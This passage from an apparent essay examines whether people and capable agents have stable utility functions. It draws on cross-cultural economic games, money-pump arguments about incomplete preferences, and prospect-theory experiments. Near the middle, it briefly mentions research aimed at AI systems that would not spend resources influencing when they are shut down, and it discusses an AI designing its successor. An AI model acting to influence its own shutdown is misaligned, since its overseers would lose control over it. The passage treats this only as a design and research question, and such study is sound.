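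The ultimatum-game data look similar for individuals. A proposer's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. The larger figure of 47% describes variation in each society's average offer, where most individual differences have cancelled out.

These figures count against the idea that the citizens of each nation share a utility function. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people learn their values, because two people in the same country may have learned from very different parents, priests and friends. Some of the differences between countries may also reflect income or law rather than anything people copied. In almost every country surveyed, people who said they were good at maths were more patient. The effect of age varied more. Patience peaked in middle age in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, but declined steadily with age elsewhere. This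 may mean that patience develops differently in different societies, or only that older and younger generations grew up in different conditions.

### From drives to values

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed an account of how people acquire values. He complained that economists assume preferences without explaining where they come from. In his account, evolution gives us drives such as hunger, affection, curiosity and anger, and we learn from rewards and punishments how to satisfy them, but we absorb far more information from what others say and do. Abstract values such as honour, charity and justice come from the combination of these drives and what we learn. Each generation restates these values in more general terms, and eventually people learn theories such as utilitarianism from books.

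Millidge thinks these values condense strategies for cooperation. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest exchange. If one cheats, he gains 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If they meet only once, each gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose that after each exchange they have a chance w of meeting again, and that a trader who has been cheated never deals honestly with the cheat again. Staying honest then earns an expected total of 3/(1 − w), and cheating earns 5 + w/(1 − w), so honesty earns more when w is above ½. Traders can rarely calculate w, but a community that teaches its children that cheating is wrong gives them a rule that usually works without calculation.

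He lists six conditions for values of this kind to develop:

1. Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. A singleton would remove this condition, and with it the safeguard that a diversity of agents provides.
2. They can gain by working together. Two agents with exactly opposed goals have nothing to trade.
3. Cheating and deception are possible, so agents need ways of preventing them.
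4. They remember how others have behaved, and reputations spread.
5. They can communicate well enough to coordinate.
6. They have limited computation. An agent that could work out exactly when cheating pays would have no need of a general rule against it.

The sixth condition makes this, like Ngo's account of coalitions, partly a theory of bounded agents.

Millidge offers a plausible story with little data. It fits the higher offers in societies that depend more on cooperation, but so would many other stories. One commenter on the talk objected that evolution could have produced cooperation in many ways, with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. On this view, the need to cooperate explains why we have some social values but not why we have these particular ones. Another commenter pointed out that companies also build reputations and keep agreements, yet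 nobody cares about a company for its own sake. Agents could meet all six conditions without caring about anyone else's welfare.

### Complicated values and changing ones

It is tempting to conclude that human values are too rich and varied for a utility function. But a utility function can be as complicated as we like. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed one in 1999 for people who dislike unfairness. In a simple version, a responder who gets a share x of the money, with x below one half, has utility

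x − a(1 − 2x),

where 1 − 2x is how much more the proposer gets and a is how much she minds. If a = 0.5, this comes to 2x − 0.5, so she rejects any offer below 25%. She is giving up money, but she is still maximising utility. We could add a term for the burden of owing someone a favour, and she would refuse large gifts as the Gnau do.

One stable utility function can also treat friends and strangers differently, provided it includes who the other person is. In an essay for Evonomics, Henrich says the games measure "market norms" for brief dealings involving cash, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A Machiguenga man who offers a stranger 15% may be very generous to his brother.

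Values that change as a person learns or moves among different people count against a stable utility function, if the function didn't specify those changes beforehand. Some findings of Henrich and colleagues hint at such changes. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% on average, and those in smaller camps offered 27%, although camps are temporary and people move freely between them. Sangu farmers in Tanzania rejected offers more often than Sangu herders did, and many Sangu switch between farming and herding during their lives.

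However, these comparisons are between different people. Generous Hadza may prefer large camps, or each Hadza may always have wanted to look generous when many people were likely to hear about it. To rule out these explanations, we would have to follow the same people as they moved between camps, and predict their offers in the new camp from their offers in the old one. If a newcomer's offers changed at once, that would suggest a response to the new situation. If they drifted towards the local average over several months, and stayed at that level after she left, that would look more like a change in values.

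### Tastes, or beliefs and constraints?

Defenders of stable utility functions can reply that culture changes what people believe and can do, but not what they want. Stigler and Becker give the strict version of this reply in their treatment of tastes. The manioc example fits the reply well, since the tradition affects what a cook believes about roots. The ultimatum game might fit too, because a proposer who wants only money will still offer half if she thinks that responders refuse anything less.

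Henrich and colleagues tested this by estimating, for each society with suitable data, which offer would have earned the most given how responders there behaved. Mean offers were higher than that, clearly so in about half of these societies. Risk aversion could explain the offers of the Shona of Zimbabwe only if proposers were indifferent between four cents for certain and a 50% chance of nine dollars, and in several other societies they would have to be even more risk-averse.

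Pessimism is a better explanation. The researchers resampled their data 1,000 times to see what an uncertain proposer might believe about refusals. Under the most pessimistic beliefs, the best offer for a Machiguenga proposer would have been 25%, and they offered 26%. Among the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, the best offer would have been 40%, and they offered 43%. So differences in beliefs could account for much of what looks like fairness.

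Constraints probably can't account for all of the variation in offers. In one Ecuadorian community, the Achuar and Quichua live side by side and often intermarry. The experimenter paired players from the two groups at random, so all proposers faced the same chance of refusal. The Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua offered 25%, though there were only 29 proposers and the two groups may have had different expectations about refusals. In the dictator game, where the other player has no power to refuse, the Orma gave 31%, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. Few of them gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students.

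Children of immigrants provide another test, because they face the laws and markets of one country but learn partly from parents who grew up in another. The economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli found that American-born women worked more if their families came from countries where more women worked. Constraints are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the women may have inherited beliefs about how a job affects a marriage rather than a taste for working. Giving people good information could help distinguish beliefs from tastes. If Quichua proposers learned exactly how often responders refuse each offer and started to play like the Achuar, we could attribute the difference to beliefs. If they believed the figures and played as before, it would be hard to deny that they wanted something different.

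### Do people shape culture to suit themselves?

The anthropologist Manvir Singh thinks that people have more influence over their culture than Henrich's account suggests. In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, he argues that people keep and pass on the practices they think serve their goals. These goals come before the practices, because natural selection has made people everywhere want food, status, security and so on. People judge a spear, a lullaby or a law by whether it seems to help them get these things.

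In *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025), Singh uses this idea to explain why unconnected societies develop similar traditions. Shamans, for instance, appear in more than 90% of the 47 cultures in one sample. People everywhere want to control illness and the weather, and they prefer healers who seem unlike ordinary humans, so healers compete by going into trances and undergoing frightening initiations. Their treatments can spread without working. Existing beliefs also affect which practices seem promising. Rainmakers in Song dynasty China, for example, used lizards because lizards look like dragons, which the Chinese associated with rain.

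Singh and Henrich each have cases that the other's account struggles to explain. Rain magic persists without bringing rain, which is easy to understand if, as Singh argues, people keep whatever seems to work. The extra steps in preparing manioc do work, but nobody can see that they do, so his account has more trouble explaining why cooks keep them. Singh himself notes that people have had trouble recognising the value of washing their hands or boiling water. The two accounts are compatible, and Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, hold that culture evolves through many mechanisms working together. One test Singh proposes is to change how effective a practice seems without changing how effective it is. If he is right, people's use of it should change too.

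His article drew 27 published commentaries in 2026. Several critics objected that he takes goals as given, even though people also acquire them from their surroundings and from each other. Another critic accepted his emphasis on individuals but argued that the psychology behind their choices need not be conscious or coherent.

If Singh is right, a person's deepest goals are much more stable than her customs, which helps the case for stable utility functions. But a utility function must also specify how she trades those goals off against each other, and culture could change every trade-off without changing the goals. Even if everyone wants both food and status, we still need to know how much food a person would give up for a given gain in status, and what gains status where she lives. A Gnau villager, for example, may protect his standing by refusing a gift that a student would happily accept.

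### Minds made of other minds

So far, cultural accounts have treated the individual as the one who has the values, even if she got them from others. In *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023) question whether any intelligence is purely individual. Ant colonies find food and build nests through the interactions of their members. Cells coordinate to grow and repair a body, and neurons compete and cooperate in a brain without a central executive. They argue that if the interactions of the parts explain each of these cases, individual intelligence has nothing left to explain. On this view, a brain is an unusually tight-knit collective, and individuals differ from groups only in degree.

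One of their examples is a simulated network in which each node adjusts only to keep its own activity near a target level. A node that receives too little input starts to draw more from its neighbours. When the researchers connected such a network to a simple simulated body, it began to follow moving objects and avoid walls, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. In another experiment, real neurons in a dish got better at the video game *Pong* within minutes.

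These results show that coordinated behaviour can emerge without anyone planning it, but not that the resulting whole lacks a stable utility function. A car also works only through the interactions of its parts, but we can predict where it will go from the driver's destination. As rodents ran a familiar maze over many days, the activity of individual cells in a brain area involved in navigation changed dramatically, but the animals kept choosing the right path. Falandays and colleagues cite this as evidence against fixed representations in the brain, but it also points towards a stable utility function, because what the animals pursued stayed the same while the activity of the cells changed.

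## Does avoiding sure losses require a utility function?

Simon's job seeker, Ngo's coalition and a person whose values change depending on who she is with all lack a stable utility function, at least some of the time. If the coherence argument is right, no very capable agent could stay that way. The argument's premises are that any agent we can't represent as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and that capable agents won't follow dominated strategies.

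Writers on AI safety often present the first premise as a theorem. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem start from axioms about preferences and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they show only that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

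Rohin Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and he proved a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent will pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3. If no cycle of moves can extract money from it, it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles like Ben's. By the end, they agreed on the mathematics and that the case for complete preferences needs a different argument.

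### Two jobs that Ana can't rank

Suppose a school offers Ana a teaching job with a $500 signing bonus (A+), and an orchestra offers her a place (B). She can't rank the two offers, and she still couldn't if the teaching job came without the bonus (A). Ana prefers A+ to A, but has a preference gap between B and both A and A+.

A preference gap differs from indifference. If Ana were indifferent between two envelopes with $10 in each, an extra dollar in one would settle her choice, but an extra $500 doesn't settle her choice of career. No utility function over the three jobs can describe this, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A+, while giving A+ a higher number than A.

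Now suppose Ana has accepted A+. She swaps it for B, and later swaps B for A. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the same job and $500 less. Philosophers call this a single-souring money pump, because she ends up with a slightly worse version of the option she started with. In a single-sweetening money pump, Ana starts with A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+. If she turns down the first swap, she keeps A when she could have had A+.

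Unlike Ben, whose preferences required him to take every swap in his circle, Ana can refuse either swap without giving up something she prefers. Thornley therefore suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, she will refuse to swap B for A. If she plans ahead, she will also escape the single-sweetening pump. She will see that she can reach A+ through B, so she will rule out keeping A and pick either B or A+.

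The policy never requires Ana to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose it did. Then she must have turned down some option X, and the policy must now forbid Y because she prefers X to it, leaving her with Z, which she likes even less than Y. By transitivity, she also prefers X to Z. But she would have foreseen that turning down X could lead only to Y or Z, so she would not have turned it down.

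### Letting the past break ties

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends the axioms with money pumps, thinks this policy is irrational. When Ana holds B and somebody offers her A, she can no longer keep A+, and none of her remaining options is better than A, so she has no reason to rule A out. His argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options that remain. Under Thornley's policy, two people who hold B and can trade it for A may have to choose differently because of what each turned down earlier.

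Gustafsson adds that protection from money pumps isn't enough to justify Ana's policy, because completing her preferences would protect her too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the pump proves that Thornley's policy is rational. But the coherence argument is supposed to predict what capable agents will be like, so all that matters here is whether an agent could follow the policy without giving up anything it wants. Ana could do so out of habit, or because she dislikes being $500 poorer than if she had stayed put.

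If the policy works, it weakens the coherence argument for the other three axioms as well as for completeness. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for those three all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned Thornley's idea into a set of theorems. He requires an agent to be safe both from pumps that its preferences force it into and from pumps that they merely allow. Under his rule, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now, roughly those to which it prefers no other available plan. It then chooses any of these that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a foreseeable sure loss or passes up a foreseeable sure gain. Its preferences needn't be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

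The proofs cover agents that make a new plan at every step and agents that reason backwards from what they will do later. For agents that replan, Petersen has to assume that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do after it. Neither proof limits the number of choices the agent may face.

### Does the policy fill the gap?

Once Ana has given up A+ for B, she will always refuse A. She seems to have acquired a preference for B over A, and if this happened often enough, her gaps might all disappear in practice. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but we can't conclude that it prefers hay, because next time it may walk to the water.

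A different set of options would show that Ana still has a gap. If she can choose among A, A+ and B, she will take A+ or B, which we could describe with a utility function that gives A+ and B the same number. If she then has to choose among A+, B and B+, where B+ is the orchestra job with a small bonus, that function predicts that she will certainly take B+, but she may well take A+.

Unexpected offers can settle some choices between options that Ana cannot compare. Suppose she turns down A+ for B, expecting no more offers, and the school then offers her A. Her policy makes her keep B, although she would have had no preference between A and B if they had been her first two offers. Petersen proves that this effect is limited in settings without chance events. Suppose her options fall into groups, such as teaching jobs and orchestra jobs, and she can compare two options only if they are in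 the same group. Then the number of options among which her choice stays open is at least the number of groups. She will always take the best-paid teaching job over the other teaching jobs, and the best-paid orchestra job over the other orchestra jobs, but nothing in her history will determine which of those two she takes.

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, objected that what matters is what the agent will do, and that once it has picked a plan, it acts just as if it had complete preferences. He is right about an agent partway through a plan, but the gap in its preferences still matters for predicting which plan it will pick.

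### A committee that signs a contract

Wentworth had proposed his own account of preference gaps in a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?*. He modelled an agent with gaps as a committee of expected utility maximisers who each hold a veto. In Ana's case, one member might rank the jobs A+, A, B and another might rank them B, A+, A. Both prefer A+ to A, but any swap between teaching and music is worse for one of them, who will veto it. The committee can't be pumped from A+ down to A, because it refuses to leave A+ for B. But if it starts with A, it will also refuse B, so it can't reach A+ through B.

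Nate Soares of MIRI later persuaded Wentworth that such a committee wouldn't last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain why with an example in which the two of them share a pizza. Their utilities are as follows:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Somebody occasionally offers to swap John and David's pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree to give up both vetoes. The pair would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

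Whether both gain from this agreement depends on which offers they expect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will have a mushroom pizza and an offer of anchovy, and an 80% chance that they will have anchovy and an offer of pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David will usually lose his anchovy and rarely get anything in return. The solution is to draw lots when they sign, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of only one quarter:

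| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| David gives his up with probability ¼ | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The lottery keeps the chance of anchovy at 80% and replaces the 20% chance of mushroom with a 20% chance of pepperoni. Both people are better off than with no agreement. A utility function will also describe the pair's preferences whatever the lottery's outcome. If David keeps his veto, the only toppings the pair still doesn't rank against each other are anchovy and pepperoni, and we can treat those two as tied.

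Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between a third option and each of them, as Ana does. If so, agents with such gaps have an incentive to remove them. They present the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, and then no lottery may suit them both. The value of holding a pizza may also change as the chances to trade it run out. And the committee plans inconsistently, thinking ahead when it signs the contract but considering only the next swap when it trades.

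### Who needs the contract?

Thornley's answer focuses on this last inconsistency. An agent that thinks ahead will trade mushroom for anchovy if it sees that pepperoni comes next, so it has nothing to gain from a contract. An agent that doesn't think ahead will never notice what it has missed, so it won't look for a contract. The argument works only if someone farsighted, such as a designer, sets the preferences of a shortsighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or a training process might play the designer's role. That would still be an important result, but the coherence argument was supposed to show that a capable agent would see its own mistake and correct it.

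Wentworth replied that even a farsighted agent may not know which trades it will be offered. Suppose Ana holds A and knows that if she swaps it for B, she has an even chance of being offered A+ later. She is then choosing between A and a coin toss between A+ and B. Thornley thinks she can treat the toss as another option and may have a preference gap between it and A too.

Thornley shows that a plausible-sounding argument for Ana taking the toss leads to a cycle of preferences. One critic insisted that she must take it because it can't leave her with anything she likes less than A and might leave her with something she likes more. By the same reasoning, Ana must prefer B to a toss between a slightly worse B and A+. She must prefer that toss to A, and prefer A to a toss between a slightly worse A and a slightly better B. Finally, she must prefer this last toss to B, which completes the cycle.

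A more modest principle survives. Suppose someone puts the teaching contract (A) in one box and the orchestra contract (B) in another, tosses a coin to decide which box goes on the left, and adds $500 to the left box. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that Ana must prefer the left box because it gives her the same chances of each job plus $500, even though she will be unable to rank the contents of the two boxes whichever way the coin falls. Ana can accept this and still be unable to rank teaching against music. It also doesn't require her to give up A for a toss between A+ and B, because the toss might not give her a teaching job.

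Thornley also found that completing one's preferences helps only if some trades are more likely than others. Suppose a shortsighted agent has to choose between A and B. In half of all cases it could have exchanged B for A+ if it had chosen B, and in the other half it could have exchanged A for B+ if it had chosen A. If it chooses A with probability p, the chance that it misses an improvement is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

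whatever p is, so a fixed preference for A or for B gains it nothing. If the first kind of case comes up 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces the chance to 40%. Getting it any lower would require the agent to think ahead, and then it could keep its gap.

Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is at best indifferent between keeping its preference gaps and filling them. Thornley concedes that this is a serious limitation. If Ana prefers A+ to A, she has a reason to resist losing that preference, because without it she would sometimes end up with A. But if a pill would make her prefer teaching to music, she has no obvious reason to refuse it, since she doesn't mind ending up as a teacher. Gaps that an agent has no reason to protect might not last. This matters to Thornley because he hopes to build AI systems with preference gaps between earlier and later shutdown,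 so that they won't spend resources on influencing when they are shut down.

### Peppers, mushrooms and side payments

Soares has published a dialogue based on his argument with Wentworth, who said it didn't significantly misrepresent his views. In the dialogue, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms in a market. Wentworth's first point is that the market's response to an offer depends on who holds the goods. Suppose an outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Given the utility functions in the dialogue, Alice would accept if she held nearly all the goods, but Bob would refuse if he held them, even though the market price is three peppers per mushroom in both cases. So no utility function over the market's total stock of peppers and mushrooms can describe its choices. Soares replies that the market may have preferences about who gets what, and that nobody should have expected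 it to care only about totals.

Wentworth then offers the market two deals. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market refuses both. Accepting both would have left Alice two peppers richer and Bob no worse off. Nobody can drain resources from this market, but it fails to take resources it could have had.

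Soares thinks that intelligent traders would accept both deals, and Alice would then give Bob one of her two extra peppers. They could both gain even if side payments were impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to face a deal that gives Alice $1m and costs Bob $1, or the same deal with the roles reversed. If they agree in advance to accept either deal, each gains about $500,000 on average.

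In the dialogue, Wentworth concedes some of this but doubts that the pancreas and the thalamus will make side payments to each other. Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at collecting sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. But Wentworth expects to learn about human values from systems that merely avoid sure losses, whereas Soares is concerned with what very capable agents would do. Committees of such agents would fill their gaps if their members could find the deals, trust each other to keep them, and agree on what is fair. The less able they are to do this, the longer we should expect the gaps to last.

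### Planning past a coin toss

The independence axiom raises a similar question about plans. Suppose Clara has Allais's preferences and faces Yudkowsky's switch, which starts on a certain $1m and costs a penny each time she moves it. A coin is tossed, and heads leaves her with nothing whatever the setting. Before the toss she prefers to switch to the 90% chance of $5m, but if the coin lands tails she prefers to switch back to the $1m.

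What happens to her depends on how she plans:

- If she is a naive chooser, she picks the plan she likes best at each moment without asking whether she will stick to it. After tails, she will have paid for both moves.
- If she is a sophisticated chooser, she predicts that she would move the switch back, so she leaves it alone. She loses nothing, but she has to settle for a 50% chance of $1m.
- If she is a resolute chooser, she moves the switch and sticks to her plan after tails, although she would by then rather have the $1m. She gets her 45% chance of $5m for a penny.

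Only the naive chooser pays for nothing. But suppose that before the toss, someone offers to charge $1 to lock the switch on the $5m gamble. A sophisticated Clara would accept, because she can't trust herself to leave the switch alone. Yet she could have had the same chance of $5m for a penny by moving the switch and not touching it again. Whether she has followed a dominated strategy depends on whether a plan counts as available to someone who knows she won't carry it out.

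The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, known as risk-weighted expected utility, on which Clara's preferences can be rational. List the outcomes from worst to best as x_1, …, x_n. The value of the gamble is

u(x_1) + Σ r(P_i)[u(x_i) − u(x_(i−1))],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n, P_i is the chance of getting x_i or better, and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. In other words, she starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

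Suppose Clara's function is r(p) = p/(2 − p), which gives chances of improvement less weight than their probabilities, and that $0, $1m and $5m have utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1 for her. She then prefers the certain $1m (worth 0.85) to the 90% chance of $5m (worth 0.82), and the 45% chance of $5m (worth 0.290) to the 50% chance of $1m (worth 0.283). These are Allais's preferences, and she still has a single utility function for money, but she doesn't weight utilities by probabilities alone.

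Buchak and Gustafsson disagree about whether a rational person may judge a gamble as a whole. Buchak thinks so, because someone can reasonably care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a gamble as well as about each outcome and its probability. Gustafsson thinks that what Clara should do after tails can't depend on what would have happened after heads, which rules out resolute choice. Clara must then be either naive, and waste pennies, or sophisticated, and pay for locks. Buchak has argued that people who judge gambles as a whole can even be rational to turn down free information, because learning something may lead them to abandon a plan they like. Most of us would find that odd, but turning down free information isn't a sure loss.

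Resolute choice is more demanding for Clara than for Ana. Ana only uses her past choices to decide between options she can't rank, whereas Clara must turn down $1m after tails even though she would rather have it. Garrabrant's couple, who planned to live in Atlanta if the job in California fell through, are in the same position as Clara.

### What advanced AI systems would gain

The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the coherence argument as it applies to AI systems roughly as capable as people. He points out that even Gustafsson has no sure-loss argument for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10% or one in a trillion. This looks strange, but in each case the penny does remove the risk. Bales adds that an AI system could violate continuity because of its values, for instance if it regarded the suffering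 of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

He also doubts that capable systems will satisfy all the other axioms. An agent loses nothing by having a weakness that nobody exploits. To exploit one, somebody must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the relevant goods. Such a person could often use lies, threats or superior knowledge instead, which also work on perfect expected utility maximisers. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies survive in competitive markets.

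Removing weaknesses also has drawbacks. It takes effort that could have gone into something more useful, such as learning about financial markets, and choosing exactly as a maximiser would in every possible situation is computationally intractable. Bales gives a third drawback, which applies when an AI system designs its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without this cycle must lack one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse.

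Bales suggests the weaker claim that the pressure to avoid losses will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation without making them full maximisers. This pressure would be stronger in situations they are likely to meet, and strongest where exploitation is a serious risk. Omohundro's argument about self-repair supported a similar conclusion. Even if a system did become a maximiser, Bales notes that this alone wouldn't help us predict its behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. We would also need to know what kinds of goals it was likely to have, and we might not need the axioms once we knew that.

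### How often do the trades come up?

If an agent has circular preferences and takes every swap it prefers, it will lose money in some possible sequence of trades. Under the conditions that Petersen sets out, an agent with preference gaps can avoid dominated strategies without filling the gaps. No theorem establishes how often a real agent will meet trades that would make it worth changing its preferences.

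Suppose deciding once and for all between teaching and music would take Ana time and worry worth $20, and leaving the matter open would lose her $500 if the wrong sequence of offers came along. Deciding is worth it only if the chance of that sequence is above 4%. Someone who changes career twice in her life can probably ignore the risk. A trading program that faces a similar sequence a thousand times a day can't, although it could plan ahead instead of settling its preferences.

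An experiment could distinguish between these responses. Researchers could start with a system that has a preference gap, after checking that a small bonus on either side doesn't settle its choice. They could then give it long experience of trades in which it can reach A+ only through B, and test it again on A+, B and B+. If it had learned to plan around its gap, it would still sometimes choose A+. If it had filled the gap, it would choose the same job every time, and a single utility function would also predict its choices from other sets of jobs. Varying the mix of trades would test Thornley's claim that a fixed preference helps a shortsighted agent only when some trades are more common than others. The researchers could also offer to fill the system's gaps for a small fee. Wentworth and Lorell's argument implies that the system should pay if it expects some trades to be more common than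 others, while Thornley's implies that a system that plans ahead should decline.

How the system is trained could distort the result. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually collect data on human preferences by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. A person with a preference gap must pick one, which can make rational judgements look like errors. If a system trained on such data turned out to have no gaps, the cause might be the forced choice rather than pressure to avoid losses.

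## Do people have stable utility functions?

No utility function fits Clara's preferences, which come from real experiments. Much of the evidence on whether people have stable utility functions comes from asking them to choose between simple gambles, because the researcher can then specify the outcomes and probabilities in advance.

### Three thousand for certain

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 95 people two choices between hypothetical sums of money. At the time, a typical household earned about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month.

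| Choice | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| First | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| Second | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect, a simple form of Allais's paradox. Let u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1. Preferring the certain 3,000 requires u(3,000) > 0.8. Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 requires 0.2 > 0.25 × u(3,000), or u(3,000) < 0.8, so no utility function fits both preferences.

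If 80% of people made one choice and 65% made the other, at least 45% must have made both. Kahneman and Tversky reported that the actual figure was more than half.

They also presented the second choice as a game with two stages. There is a 75% chance that the game ends at the first stage with nothing. Players who get through receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they must choose between these before the game starts. The overall chances are again 25% of winning 3,000 or 20% of winning 4,000. This time 78% chose the 3,000, compared with 35% before. Buchak's theory, which can accommodate Clara's preferences, can't accommodate this change, because the two versions offer the same gambles.

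Another pair of questions differed only in the starting point. Some people imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Others imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups chose between ending up with 1,500 and tossing a coin for 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group, 84% took the certain amount, and in the second, 69% took the gamble.

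Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums to local incomes. Kahneman and Tversky had relied on 13 comparisons between questions, and 12 of them held up when the researchers combined the data from all the countries. The three comparisons described here held up in every country, but most effects were smaller than in 1979. The share choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 was 51%, down from 65% in 1979 and indistinguishable from an even split, although people still moved towards the larger prize when the chances shrank.

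### How much of this is noise?

The size of the majority matters because people often answer the same question differently a few minutes later. Suppose someone maximises expected utility but makes a random error each time she compares two options. She slightly prefers the certain 3,000 and picks it 80% of the time. Dividing every chance by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. In the information-cost model, mistakes are more common when less is at stake, so if she starts out leaning towards neither option, she picks the 25% chance of 3,000 only 59% of the time. She seems to have moved towards the riskier option, although her utility function hasn't changed.

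In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people to state amounts instead of choosing between options. One question might ask what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. The matching question asks what prize, won with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected utility maximiser should give the same answer to both. Individuals often gave different answers, but the differences did not lean systematically in either direction.

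In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that noise distorts valuations too. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the prize. The 80% chance of 4,000 then has an expected utility of about 50.6, the same as 2,560 for certain. If she is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the expected utility by 5, her average answer to the first question is 2,585. In the second question all the expected utilities are a quarter as large, so an error of 5 has the same effect as an error of 20 in the first, and her average answer is 2,960. If her errors were much larger in the first question, her average answer would be higher there instead. Noise can therefore create a difference between the average answers or hide one.

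They recommend a stricter test of choices. The noisy maximiser's share for the safer option fell from 80% to 59%, but under this model of error it could never fall below 50%. So they count a common-ratio effect only when a majority chooses the safer option in the first question and a majority chooses the riskier one in the second. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% pass this test and 7% show the opposite pattern. Kahneman and Tversky's original result passes easily, and the combined result from the 19 countries is borderline.

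Noise could still explain a reversed majority if it affected the two questions very differently. For example, two thirds of people might prefer the safer option in both questions, but always choose it in the first and pick at random in the second. If everyone else always chose the riskier option, the safer option's share would fall from two thirds to one third. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a test which allows for this can hardly ever detect a real effect. When they simulated people who clearly violated expected utility theory, the permissive test detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 runs, while their own test detected it in 9,727.

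They also found that the effect depends heavily on the numbers in the questions. A simulated person whose preferences violate expected utility theory reversed her choice in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. In the others, one option was good enough that she chose it both times. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, which covered a wider range of numbers than earlier experiments, 10% of the comparisons showed the effect and 10% showed its opposite. So a utility function with some noise may predict most of a person's choices between gambles, and fail mainly when the options are close in value.

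### Gains, losses and weights

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation, prospect theory, changes two parts of the expected utility formula. The value of a gamble becomes

V = Σ w(p_i)v(x_i),

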